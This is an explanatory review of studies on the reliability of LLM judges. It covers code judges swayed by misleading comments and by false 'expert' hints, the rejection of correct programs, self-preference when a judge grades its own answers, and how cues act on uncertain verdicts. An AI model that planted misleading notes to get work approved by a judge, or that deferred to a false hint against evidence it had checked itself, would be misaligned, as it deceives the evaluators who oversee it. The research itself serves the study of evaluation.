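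Models this small are weak judges. A general-purpose Qwen configuration gave a verdict in the required format only about 44% of the time. Zhao and colleagues also tested a GPT model but don't specify its version. Calling the correct program a refined revision raised the GPT model's accuracy on the program-writing task from 80.0% to 89.2%, mostly because it did better on hard pairs. On the test-output task, a note saying that the correct answer included rich formatting and trivia lowered accuracy from 77.5% to 61.0%.

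To save money, the researchers tested GPT only with the note on the correct program, so its accuracy may have risen only because it favours anything described as refined. Putting the same note on a wrong program lowered the accuracy of both Qwen models.

Some of these notes would be useful evidence if true. For example, a revision edited for correctness is probably better than the draft. A note deserves some trust when it appears in the judge's instructions, but less when it is a comment inside the code, because the comment comes from the author whose work is being judged.

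### Rejecting correct code and accepting bad feedback

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that the LLM judges they tested were too strict. They took more than 700 Python tasks from three benchmarks, each with a correct program and a faulty one, and asked the judges whether each program met its requirements. With one prompt, they asked only for a yes or no. With another, they also asked for an explanation, and with a third, they asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no.

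The table gives the results on HumanEval, a benchmark of short functions.

| Prompt | GPT-4o: correct rejected / faulty accepted | Claude Sonnet 4.5: correct rejected / faulty accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 26.2% / 2.4% | 26.2% / 2.4% |
| With an explanation | 58.5% / 0% | 34.1% / 1.2% |
| With an explanation and a fix | 73.2% / 0% | 36.0% / 0.6% |

Both judges became stricter when the prompt asked for more work. With the longest prompt, GPT-4o rejected almost three quarters of the correct programs. That prompt asked for the verdict first, so writing the explanation cannot have changed the verdict. More likely, a request to describe and fix faults implies that the program has some.

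In their explanations, the judges rarely objected to style. In 48% of the 4,190 wrongful rejections, the judge claimed a mistake in the logic, usually without giving an input that would reveal it. In another 14%, it relied on a requirement that the task didn't contain. Jin and Chen acknowledge that some of the other rejections may be defensible, because a brief task description can have more than one reasonable reading.

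They reduced the problem by running code. When a judge rejected a program and offered a fix, their system ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and some additional ones. If the original passed and the fix made no difference or broke something, the system overturned the rejection. On HumanEval, this lowered Claude's wrongful rejections from 46.0% to 8.7% in a new run, while the share of faulty programs it accepted rose from 1.9% to 3.1%. But the system relied on the same tests that the benchmark uses to define a correct answer, so anyone who had those tests could check the original program without the judge.

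Other judges accept too much, including most of the 14 LLMs that Jain and colleagues had judge feedback on students' faulty programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of the invalid feedback, 53.5%, but it also accepted the smallest share of the valid feedback, 83.8%. A majority vote of all 14 caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback, because a majority vote repeats any error that most of the judges make. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four judges objected raised this to 30.9%, and the group still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

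Over-acceptance and over-rejection are compatible because two things determine a judge's errors: how well it can tell correct work from wrong, and how sure it has to be before it accepts. A simple model from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, treats them separately. Suppose that the judge forms an impression of each program, that correct programs make a better impression on average, and that the judge accepts everything above some cut-off. If the impressions follow bell curves of equal width, then

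separation = *z*(share of correct programs accepted) − *z*(share of wrong programs accepted)

Here *z* converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For GPT-4o on Moon and colleagues' Python programs, the separation is 1.36 with no comment, 1.44 with "correct code" and 1.20 with the misleading comments. The share of all programs it accepted changed much more, from 61% with no comment to 71% with "correct code" and 39% with the misleading comments, so by this measure the comments mostly moved GPT-4o's cut-off for accepting a program.

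With a separation of 1.36, a cut-off halfway between the two averages would correctly classify 75% of the correct programs and 75% of the wrong ones. Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a judge that better distinguishes correct programs from wrong ones.

GPT-4o can be a lenient judge of code on one test and a strict one on another. It accepted 37% of the wrong Python programs in Moon and colleagues' experiment but only 2.4% of the faulty ones on HumanEval, where it rejected more of the correct programs. The two tests used different prompts and different kinds of mistakes. The HumanEval mistakes were planted in short functions, while Moon and colleagues used real contest entries whose mistakes were probably harder to see.

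### Judges that can run the program

Current systems often let the judge run code, query a database or open files before it decides. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this protects the judge from misleading hints. Four judges assessed whether an AI agent had completed its task in about 980 attempts from five collections. About half the attempts came from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked part of SWE-bench, and the rest involved databases, files, computer terminals and web research. Automatic checks supplied the correct verdicts.

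Each judge first assessed every attempt three times without a hint, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated this, telling the judge in one sentence of the instructions that an expert had already reviewed the attempt and reached the opposite conclusion.

In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. Without a hint, the judge queried the database, found all 200 records and passed the work with a stated confidence of 0.99. With the false hint, it again found all 200 records and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but it deferred to the expert and failed the work with a stated confidence of 0.70.

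The table gives the results over all five collections. The share of correct verdicts that the hint overturned is calculated from the study's counts.

| Judge | Accuracy with no hint | Correct verdicts overturned | Accuracy if only correct verdicts get a hint | Accuracy if every verdict gets a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 38% | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 28% | 50.5% | 62.8% |
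| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 24% | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 11% | 66.8% | 75.1% |

The last column is higher because a hint that contradicts a wrong verdict can lead the judge to correct it. Sonnet made 81 such corrections and 78 new errors. Opus was the most accurate judge without hints but the least accurate when all the hints were false, so accuracy without hints was a poor predictor of how easily a judge could be misled.

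Across all the judges, the stronger hint overturned about a quarter of correct verdicts, and a much weaker hint, from someone who admitted to having only skimmed the work, overturned 8%.

Being able to run tests helped some judges more than others. On SWE-bench Verified, an opinion attributed to an expert overturned 3% of Sonnet's correct verdicts but 37% of Opus's. Sonnet had produced the work under review, which may have made it less likely to change its verdicts. SWE-bench Verified was also the only collection where false claims of success misled the judges more often than false claims of failure, so the greater risk with software patches was that a judge would approve broken work. False claims of success overturned 36% of correct verdicts, compared with 21% for false claims of failure.

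The two Claude judges changed correct verdicts more often after investigating for longer. In 67% of Sonnet's harmful changes and 75% of Opus's, the judge had reached the right conclusion and then overruled it. The other two judges more often stopped investigating too early or invented a reason to agree with the hint. A test result settles the verdict only if the system records that result directly, because an LLM with the final say can disregard it.

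Brown and colleagues also added a line telling Sonnet to distrust earlier reviews and reach its own conclusion. In that test, the share of correct verdicts that the hint overturned fell from 18% to 5%, but the share of wrong verdicts that the hint corrected also fell, from 30% to 12%. They wrote the instruction knowing what kind of hint to expect, so it might work less well against other kinds.

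## Judges marking their own answers: what a known correct answer reveals

When developers use an LLM judge to compare models, some of the answers may be the judge's own. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to choose its own answer over another model's. This is legitimate if the judge's answer is better and harmful if it is worse, but on essays, summaries and chat it is hard to tell which answer is better.

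### The ambiguity without an answer key

If a judge compares its own essays with another model's and chooses its own 70% of the time, it may be favouring itself or it may write better essays. Human marks can only partly show which is true, because the graders' tastes may differ from the judge's.

In the Estonian exam study, *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, an LLM wrote 20 essays for a trial exam. GPT-4.1 gave 19 of them the full 27 marks and the other one 26. With the same grading prompt, it gave students' essays an average of 18.2. Human graders gave the students' essays an average of 13.95 and rarely awarded full marks. GPT-4.1 may favor machine-written prose, but the LLM's essays may also have been excellent, particularly as its writing prompt summarized the marking criteria.

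Early research on self-preference had the same problem. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that models better at recognizing their own news summaries also preferred them more strongly. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) found that judges rated text higher than people did when it was predictable to the judges, as their own text usually would be.

### Eleven judges and questions with known answers

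Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, avoided the ambiguity by using questions with known answers: 500 mathematics problems, 1,000 multiple-choice factual questions and short programming tasks with tests. Eleven open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families answered the questions, then judged their own answers against those of seven other models, ranging from the small Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. The judges did not see which model had written each answer.

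Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and could choose either answer or call a tie. An answer won if the judge chose it both times, or chose it once and called a tie once. If the judge chose a different answer each time, the result was a tie.

The researchers calculated three rates for each judge and rival, then averaged them over the seven rivals:

overall self-preference = times the judge chose its own answer / all comparisons

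legitimate share = times it chose its own right answer over a wrong one / times it chose its own answer when exactly one was right

harmful rate = times it chose its own wrong answer over a right one / times only the rival was right

Here are ten invented comparisons with one rival.

| Who was right | Comparisons | Judge chose itself | Judge chose the rival | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the judge | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
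| Only the rival | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The judge chose its own answer in six of the ten comparisons, so its overall self-preference is 60%. In five of those six, exactly one answer was right, and the judge's answer was the right one in four of those five, so the legitimate share is 80%. In two of the ten comparisons, only the rival's answer was right, and the judge chose its own answer in one of them, so the harmful rate is 50%.

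The table gives the main results. The correlations are across the 11 judges, and the other rows are for Qwen2.5-72B, the largest.

| | Mathematics | Factual questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of accuracy in answering with accuracy in judging | 0.795 | 0.708 | 0.899 |
| Correlation of accuracy in answering with overall self-preference | 0.801 | 0.817 | 0.771 |
| Qwen2.5-72B: overall self-preference | 55% | 52% | 31% |
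| Qwen2.5-72B: legitimate share | 97% | 84% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-72B: harmful rate | 86% | 73% | 63% |

Models that solved more problems were better judges. They also chose their own answers more often, mostly because those answers were more often right. In mathematics, when the largest Qwen and Llama models chose their own answers, those answers were correct about 95% to 97% of the time. But when Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and its rival was right, it still chose its own answer 86% of the time.

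The legitimate share and the harmful rate can both be high because a strong model is rarely the only one to get a problem wrong. Suppose that on 200 problems exactly one of the two answers is right, and the judge wrote the right one on 193. If the judge chooses its own answer on all 193 and on six of the other seven, it is right in 193 of the 199 cases where it chooses itself, a legitimate share of 97%. But it also chooses itself on six of the seven problems it got wrong, a harmful rate of 86%.

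The 86% average is less reliable because it gives every rival equal weight. Qwen's harmful rate was 100% against five weak rivals, 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral Small. Weak models rarely solve a problem that Qwen gets wrong, and the legitimate shares imply that none of the 100% figures can be based on more than 11 problems. Against one of the five, Phi-3.5, the legitimate share was also 100%, which would mean that Qwen never chose its own wrong answer over a right one. Phi-3.5 probably solved none of the problems that Qwen got wrong, which would make the 100% harmful rate for that pair an artefact.

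### Favouring itself or failing at the problem

A judge can have a high harmful rate without favouring its own work. If it repeats its mistake when it marks, it would accept the same wrong answer from any model. If it cannot tell which answer is right, it may choose on superficial grounds.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, introduced a control for this. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and replaced the judge's answer with one from a third model that had also lost to that rival. The judge then compared the replacement with the same rival answer. If it chooses the replacement as often as it chose its own answer, authorship makes no difference.

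excess self-preference = probability of choosing its own worse answer − probability of choosing another model's worse answer

They applied the control to the data or methods of four earlier studies, including Chen and colleagues', with 37,448 comparisons in all. The table gives some of the results. The figures for other models' answers are calculated from the other two columns.

| Judge and task | Chose its own worse answer | Chose another model's worse answer | Excess |
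|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, factual questions | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 points |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat requests | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 points |

On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and Roytburg and colleagues attribute that share to the judge's uncertainty. With the control applied, about half of the experiments no longer showed a statistically significant effect. In mathematics, the remaining self-preference was zero or negative for seven of the 11 judges.

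The average does not show the difference between weak and strong judges. For Qwen2.5-72B, the control removed only 60% to 69% of the effect on the three kinds of question that Chen and colleagues used. Its excess in mathematics was the largest of the 11 judges', but that result is based on only 20 cases. The claim that stronger models have more harmful self-preference is therefore still partly supported, but the effect is much smaller than the 86% figure suggests.

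Confident mistakes, as well as uncertainty, could explain the 89.6%, because the control shows only that the judge would often have chosen a wrong answer whoever wrote it. As evidence for uncertainty, the researchers report that a judge's votes on a set of questions were split about as evenly when it judged itself as when it judged another model. They also repeated the test using only replacements that reached the same wrong answer as the judge, which separates a preference for the judge's conclusion from a preference for its way of presenting it. Averaged over mathematics, facts and programming, Qwen2.5-72B's excess fell from 13 points to 8, but that of Llama 3.3 70B rose from 4 to 13. A shared mistake therefore does not explain the whole excess for these two judges.

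The control is weaker on tasks without an answer key. Two wrong answers to an equation are equally wrong, but two summaries that both lose to a third can differ greatly in quality, and other LLMs decided which summary was worse. GPT-4's negative result on news summaries may have arisen because some replacements came from newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3, and were better than GPT-4's own, which would hide any self-preference. The result still undermines the early evidence from summaries, because GPT-4's choice of its own weaker summaries no longer shows that it favoured itself.

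### Reasoning before the verdict

In Chen and colleagues' main experiment, the judges gave verdicts without writing any reasoning. The researchers then had some judges reason step by step before answering, and also tested versions of the same models trained to produce long chains of reasoning. The table shows the harmful rate for three of the pairs.

| Judge and task | No reasoning | Step-by-step reasoning | Long-reasoning version |
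|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, mathematics | 71% | 56% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, programming | 50% | 30% | 5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, factual questions | 73% | 69% | 62% |

Reasoning helped most in mathematics and programming, where working through the problem can expose a mistake. It helped less on factual questions, perhaps because a model that doesn't know a fact usually can't derive it. The long-reasoning versions also wrote their own answers, so they were wrong on different questions, which may explain part of the change in the last column. Qwen2.5-72B was not in this test, so the results don't show how far reasoning would lower the 86%.

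Roytburg and colleagues found less consistent benefits when they combined step-by-step reasoning with their control. Llama 3.3 70B's excess on factual questions fell from 23 points to 10, but Qwen2.5-14B's excess in mathematics rose from −3 to 18. These comparisons are rough because the number of questions differed greatly between the two conditions. Reasoning evidently makes a judge choose fewer wrong answers, including its own, but there is little evidence that it stops authorship from affecting the judge's choices.

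### Twenty models and answers of equal quality

In June 2026, Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* reported that greater capability does not reduce self-preference and "can worsen it". The article is based on *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tries to measure self-preference on open-ended tasks without human marks.

Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each model then judged its own answers against equally good ones from other models. It saw each pair in both orders, and its choice counted only if it picked the same answer both times.

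As a baseline, each model also judged pairs of equally good answers by two other models, with one answer in each pair designated as the target. The bias is the difference between two rates:

bias = share of pairs in which the judge chose itself − share of baseline pairs in which it chose the target

Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose itself 74.1% of the time and the target 43.4% of the time, for a bias of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose itself 19.3% of the time and the target 42.2%, for a bias of −22.9 points. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three were close to neutral.

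The baseline corrects for judges that often change their verdict when the order of the answers changes. It does not correct for style, although Yang and colleagues say that it does. Suppose a judge always chooses the longer answer and always writes the longest one itself. It would choose itself every time and the target half the time, giving it a bias score of 50 points, even though it would have chosen the same answers whoever wrote them. The standard of equal quality also depends on two LLMs whose scores correlated at only 0.66. Three human experts sorted 1,000 of the answers into groups of equal quality. On pairs that the researchers had chosen to be difficult, the experts' grouping agreed with the automatic one 79.8% of the time.

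The study found no clear relationship between the quality of a model's answers and its bias. Among the 13 models that could reliably recognize a much better answer, six noticeably favoured their own answers, four favoured those of others, and three did neither. This supports the claim that a capable model is not necessarily a neutral judge, but not the headline claim that capability can worsen the bias, because comparing 20 different models can't show what happens when one of them improves.

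The results don't settle whether self-preference is stronger on some kinds of task than on others, because the study's tables conflict. For one Qwen model, the bias in text generation is 0.86 in one table and 0.34 in another.

### From equations to essays

Chen and colleagues argue that their findings should extend to subjective tasks for two reasons. First, the causes of self-preference, such as a model's familiarity with its own style, are properties of the model and don't disappear when the task changes. Second, many subjective tasks have parts that can be checked. A persuasive essay, for example, contains factual claims and logical steps as well as a style of argument.

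The weak point is that familiarity with style may not have caused the harmful choices in their experiment. Roytburg and colleagues' control suggests that judges made most of those choices because they failed at the problem, and an essay has no single answer for a judge to get wrong. If that failure is the main cause, the 86% is weak evidence about essays. The argument about checkable parts is sounder, but covers only those parts. A judge that believes a false date may overlook it in its own essay, but we can't infer from this whether it will find its own essay more persuasive.

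Direct evidence from subjective tasks is mixed. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the influence of writing style by having ten recent models choose sets of 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. Each model then scored all the sets from 1 to 7 without being told which model had chosen them. Seven of the ten gave their own sets higher average scores than other models' sets. But Kimi K2.6, which was among the models that favoured their own sets most, also received high scores from nearly every other judge.

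The average self-preference was 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the sets and each judge's severity, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. With those two judges included, it was 0.18, but a further analysis that let the effect vary by judge again found no significant self-preference.

Sets labelled "your own selection" scored 0.43 points higher than sets labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with written research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered the score for feasibility.

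Self-preference was much clearer where judges read full answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models from 2026 answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question, with the names hidden. Their measure keeps the answer the same and changes only the judge:

rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own author

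If the other judges rank an answer fourth on average and its author ranks it second, the bias is +2. All eight models had a positive bias, which averaged 1.22 places and ranged from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

This measure can separate self-preference from good writing better than a win rate. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other judges also put its answers near the top, so its bias was only 0.97. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answer above 30.2% of its competitors but still had a bias of 0.73.

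Removing the marking criteria left the average bias almost unchanged, at 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions. Showing the models' names reduced it by 0.09. Chae and colleagues' labels had a different effect, possibly because the words "your own" are a stronger cue than a model's name in a list of eight. The bias therefore doesn't depend on names, and Ansari and colleagues suggest that judges respond to features such as style, formatting and preferred kinds of evidence.

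A judge may also apply the same view of what good medical advice includes when it writes answers and when it grades them. If GPT-5.6 Sol gives more weight to cautions about side effects than other models do, it will both include them in its answers and score them highly. Whether that is harmful depends on whether doctors value them too, and physicians had not yet finished their review for the study.

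These two studies are consistent if self-preference comes mostly from how an answer is written or what it includes. When Chae and colleagues gave judges none of their own prose to recognize or like, the preference disappeared. Essays are all prose, so the medical result is probably the better guide to essay scoring, although medical answers also contain facts that a judge can get wrong.

In schools, an LLM judge marks its own writing only when a student has used the same model. A general preference for machine-written text would affect more students. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that models share such a preference, with no detectable extra preference for their own text. If that holds for essays, students who use any LLM could gain an advantage, and choosing a judge from another model family would not remove it.

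Testing this on essays would require several human graders for each essay, in place of the answer key. They could mark essays by students and by several models, including the judge, without knowing who wrote them. Researchers could then compare the judge's marks for essays that the graders marked equally. If the judge gave its own essays 75, other models' essays 73 and students' essays 68, the two-point gap between its own essays and other models' would be a preference for its own writing, and the five-point gap between other models' essays and students' would be a preference for machine writing in general.

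## Why judges behave differently when the answer can be checked

LLM judges are often less influenced by surface cues when they grade easy mathematics than when they grade essays, though there are many exceptions. Four explanations are plausible, and each leads to a different prediction.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The judge can work out the answer, so it hardly needs other clues. | Within one subject, cues matter more on problems that the judge finds hard. |
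| Vague criteria leave open which mark an answer of a given quality deserves. | Judges disagree more when criteria are vague, and a specific rubric reduces bias. |
| Training text links informal style with poor work. | Judges penalize whatever goes with poor work in that text, in every subject. |
| Coarse scales hide bias on easy tasks. | A finer measure shows that style has an effect in easy mathematics too. |

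More than one of these explanations can be true. For example, training could lead the judge to link style with quality, while its ability to check the answer determines how much that link affects its judgments.

### How much weight a cue gets

A simple statistical model makes the first explanation precise. Suppose the judge has two estimates of an answer's quality, one from checking the content and one from the style. Each has a spread, the standard deviation of its errors. If the errors are independent, the most accurate way to combine the estimates is to weight each by its precision, which is 1 divided by the squared spread:

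mark = (check/*c*² + style/*s*²) / (1/*c*² + 1/*s*²)

Style's share of the total weight is *c*²/(*c*² + *s*²), where *c* is the spread of the check and *s* is the spread of the style estimate.

Suppose an answer deserves 9 but its informal wording suggests 6, and *s* is 1.5.

| Spread of the judge's check | Weight on style | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4% | 8.9 |
| 0.75 | 20% | 8.4 |
| 1.5 | 50% | 7.5 |
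| 3 | 80% | 6.6 |

The same arithmetic raises the scores of bad answers that look good. If an answer deserves 3 but is polished enough to look like an 8, a judge with a spread of 0.3 gives it 3.2, and a judge with a spread of 1.5 gives it 5.5.

If informal answers are worse on average, a judge can reasonably use style as a clue, because doing so makes its marks more accurate overall. This is still unfair to a student who writes a good answer informally, and a perturbation test correctly measures the reliance on style as bias.

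The model assumes that the judge correctly estimates how reliable its check is. Suppose the judge gets the problem wrong, concludes that the informal but correct answer deserves 3, and treats its check as having a spread of 0.3. The answer then gets 3.1, so style has almost no effect, but the mark is about six points too low. Something similar may happen when a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one, so a small style effect doesn't show that a judge is checking well.

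### Cues mostly change uncertain verdicts

Lukassen and colleagues tested decision models that return probabilities, which show each model's confidence before a cue appeared. For all but two kinds of cue, 30% of verdicts given with a probability below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. In a regression that controlled for the type of cue and the model, each extra 0.1 of confidence roughly halved the odds of a flip.

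*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) found a similar pattern when the cue was the judge's earlier verdicts in the same conversation. Twelve models answered yes or no to whether code was ready for use, whether a comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. They judged each item in a fresh conversation and again after 5 to 50 other verdicts, which in the main conditions were 90% "yes" or 90% "no". Overall, the earlier verdicts shifted the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points in their direction. The effect was larger on items where a model's answers in fresh conversations had varied (effect size 0.36) than on items where they had always been the same (0.15).

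Temkit also labelled each item as clear or ambiguous, which helps separate the first two explanations. Ambiguous items showed more bias overall, but among items the judge was sure about, they showed little more bias than clear ones. The judge's uncertainty therefore seems to matter more than whether people find the item debatable. This evidence is preliminary because it comes from only 63 items.

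Arithmetic alone may explain part of the pattern. If a cue raises the log-odds of a "no" by 0.5 on every item, an item with a 50% chance of a "no" goes to 62%, but one with a 2% chance goes only to about 3%, a change that ten repetitions would rarely reveal. A judge that was equally susceptible on every item would therefore still look more robust on the items it was sure of. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare shifts in log-odds rather than count flipped verdicts.

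The two exceptions in Lukassen and colleagues' data were an emotional tone and an invented citation on the better answer, which flipped even confident verdicts. The rewriting may have made the emotional answers less clear, in which case some of those flips were justified. *Inside the Unfair Judge* offers some support for this. Human readers had checked that its changes of tone preserved quality, and its negative change of tone lowered the marks of Llama 3.1 8B by only 0.07 points on a ten-point scale. However, that judge was scoring single answers, and the rewrites may have been milder than those of Lukassen and colleagues.

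The false expert hints in the experiment by Brown and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the first explanation. In their database example, the judge confirmed that all 200 records were there but still failed the work. If its stated confidences are probabilities, the hint lowered its belief that the work had succeeded from 99% to 30%. That drop would be reasonable only if the expert's verdict were about 230 times as likely when the work had failed as when it had succeeded, which corresponds to an expert who is right 99.6% of the time. The judge had no evidence that the expert was this reliable, and a good check doesn't prevent errors when a judge overrates a hint this much.

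### Are judges more biased on harder questions?

If the first explanation is right, judges should show more bias on harder problems within a subject, but the available tests are indirect. *Inside the Unfair Judge* used the same cues on nine sets of 500 questions. One negative cue was a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful, and another attributed the answer to GPT-2, a very old model. The table shows how the cues affected Llama 3.1 8B's marks on five of the sets. The first column of figures is an average calculated from the study's results for seven negative cues.

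| Questions | Average loss from negative cues | Gain from a note that the answer had been carefully revised |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.78 | 1.15 |
| Everyday common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Social stereotypes (BBQ) | 0.93 | 0.74 |

School mathematics had the smallest average loss of all nine sets. Every negative cue caused a smaller loss there than on graduate-level science, although two of the seven differences were within the noise. The note about careful revision also had its smallest effect on school mathematics and its largest on graduate-level science, as expected if judges rely on what they are told about an answer when they can't check it.

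Difficulty doesn't explain all the differences in the table, however. Everyday common-sense questions showed about the same loss as graduate-level science, mainly because the note about unhappy reviewers caused a loss of 2.46 points on them, compared with 1.21 in school mathematics. Other people's opinions may seem more relevant to common sense than to arithmetic. The cue that attributed an answer to a disliked group caused its largest loss on the questions about stereotypes. A cue's effect evidently depends on the topic too, so comparing different subjects can't isolate the effect of difficulty.

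Lukassen and colleagues found the opposite for mathematics. Verdicts on school word problems were more likely to flip than verdicts on harder competition problems. But both solutions in each pair were correct, so the judge only had to decide which was better presented, and the difficulty of the mathematics may hardly have mattered.

Their results for users' requests don't fit a simple scale of subjectivity either. Verdicts on pairs of programs were the least likely to flip, with 0.40 times the odds of verdicts on general answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, after allowing for how sure the judge was. Verdicts on pairs of role-play replies were the second least likely to flip, at 0.61 times the odds, although role play is highly subjective.

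### How far apart the two answers are

The results for role play may have more to do with the gap in quality between the two answers. A cue can easily change a judge's choice between two nearly equal answers, but not between a good answer and a terrible one. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that this gap affects how consistent judges are and how often they disagree with people.

The weighting model shows why. Suppose an informal answer deserves 9 and a polished one deserves 8, though its style suggests 9. A judge with a spread of 0.3 scores them 8.9 and 8.0 and correctly prefers the informal answer. A judge with a spread of 1.5 scores them 7.5 and 8.5 and wrongly prefers the polished one. But if the polished answer deserves 8.9, even the first judge prefers it, by 8.90 to 8.88.

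*Justice or Prejudice?*, the study that introduced the CALM tests, reports that bias was stronger on users' requests than on mathematics and science questions, and suggests this was because the gap in quality between answers was larger in mathematics and science. A more basic problem with the comparison is that the study used different cues on the two sets. Its judges were also noisier on users' requests, where they repeated only 90% of their verdicts when nothing had changed, compared with 99% on mathematics and science.

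Subtracting the changes that occur on repetition alters the comparison. Averaged over the six judges, an emotional tone then changed about 30 of 100 verdicts in mathematics and science, and padding changed about 7. On users' requests, six cues changed about 12 of 100 verdicts on average, and the largest effect, about 21, came from a claim that most people preferred one answer. The strongest bias was therefore on the questions with correct answers, though the doubts about the emotional rewrites apply here as well.

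*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) makes a fairer comparison because it uses the same kinds of cue on two datasets. Made-up details about an answer's source, its age or its author's education shifted verdicts by an average of 23% on creative writing and 18% on factual explanations. This supports the idea that bias increases with subjectivity, but the difference is modest. It is also weak evidence about mathematics, because one correct factual explanation can still be better than another.

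### Vague criteria and disagreement between judges

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for the second explanation. Twelve graduate students and six LLM judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated 25 items from each of six collections. The study reports the reliability of each panel's average rating as an intraclass correlation (ICC).

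Larger panels have more reliable averages, so comparing 12 people with six LLMs flatters the people. For a panel of *k* raters with reliability *R*, the reliability of a single rater is

*R* / (*k* − (*k* − 1)*R*)

The last two columns of the table use this formula.

| Task | 12 people | 6 LLMs | One person | One LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.978 | 0.969 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
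| Toxicity of a statement | 0.953 | 0.963 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Quality of a chat reply | 0.899 | 0.632 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Quality of a summary | 0.930 | 0.573 | 0.53 | 0.18 |

In the single-rater figures, both people and LLMs are less reliable on open-ended tasks, but the drop is much larger for LLMs. One LLM is more reliable than one person on the first two tasks, but only about half as reliable for chat replies and about a third as reliable for summaries. The panel figures, by contrast, suggest that people remain reliable on open-ended tasks while LLMs do not.

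Li and colleagues call the first two tasks "objective-like", but the answers still depend on people's opinions of how similar two sentences are or how toxic a statement is. Judges can therefore agree closely without an objective answer if the criterion is narrow enough. The study has no separate test of mathematics or code, so it can't show whether having an objectively correct answer has an effect beyond that of a clear criterion.

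Another of the six collections, TruthfulQA, asks factual questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. The agreement between the average human rating and the average LLM rating was 0.565, about the same as the 0.582 for summaries. These questions have correct answers, but the raters had no key. This fits the first explanation, since a correct answer is little help to a judge that can't be sure what it is.

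If the second explanation is right, judges should also be inconsistent when the scale changes, because they have no fixed idea of what a 3 or a 7 means. Li and colleagues had each LLM rate the same items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. After conversion to a common scale, agreement between a judge's own ratings averaged 0.95 for toxicity but 0.74 for chat replies. On chat replies, the weakest judge, Mistral 7B, fell to 0.48 while Llama 3.3 70B fell only to 0.87, so the judge's ability matters even when the criterion is vague.

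A low ICC can occur without large errors. The average gap between the human and LLM ratings was 8.5% of the scale for chat replies and 10.2% for sentence similarity, but the ICCs were 0.517 and 0.905 respectively. The ICC compares disagreement with the variation between items, so the same gap produces a lower ICC when the answers are close in quality. Some of the drop in ICC on open-ended tasks may therefore come from the choice of items.

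### Teachers with and without a rubric

David Quinn, an education researcher at the University of Southern California, tested whether clearer criteria reduce teachers' bias. In Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading*, he describes showing 1,549 American teachers a short story, supposedly by a second-grade boy, about his weekend. Only the name of the boy's brother differed between the two versions. It was Dashawn in one, to suggest a Black author, and Connor in the other, to suggest a white one.

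The teachers first rated the story on a seven-point scale from "far below grade level" to "far above grade level", with no further criteria. About 35% of those who read the Connor version rated it at grade level or above, compared with about 30% for the Dashawn version, a gap of 4.7 percentage points. The teachers then used a four-point rubric that asked only how well the writer recounted an event. About 37% of each group gave the story one of the top two ratings.

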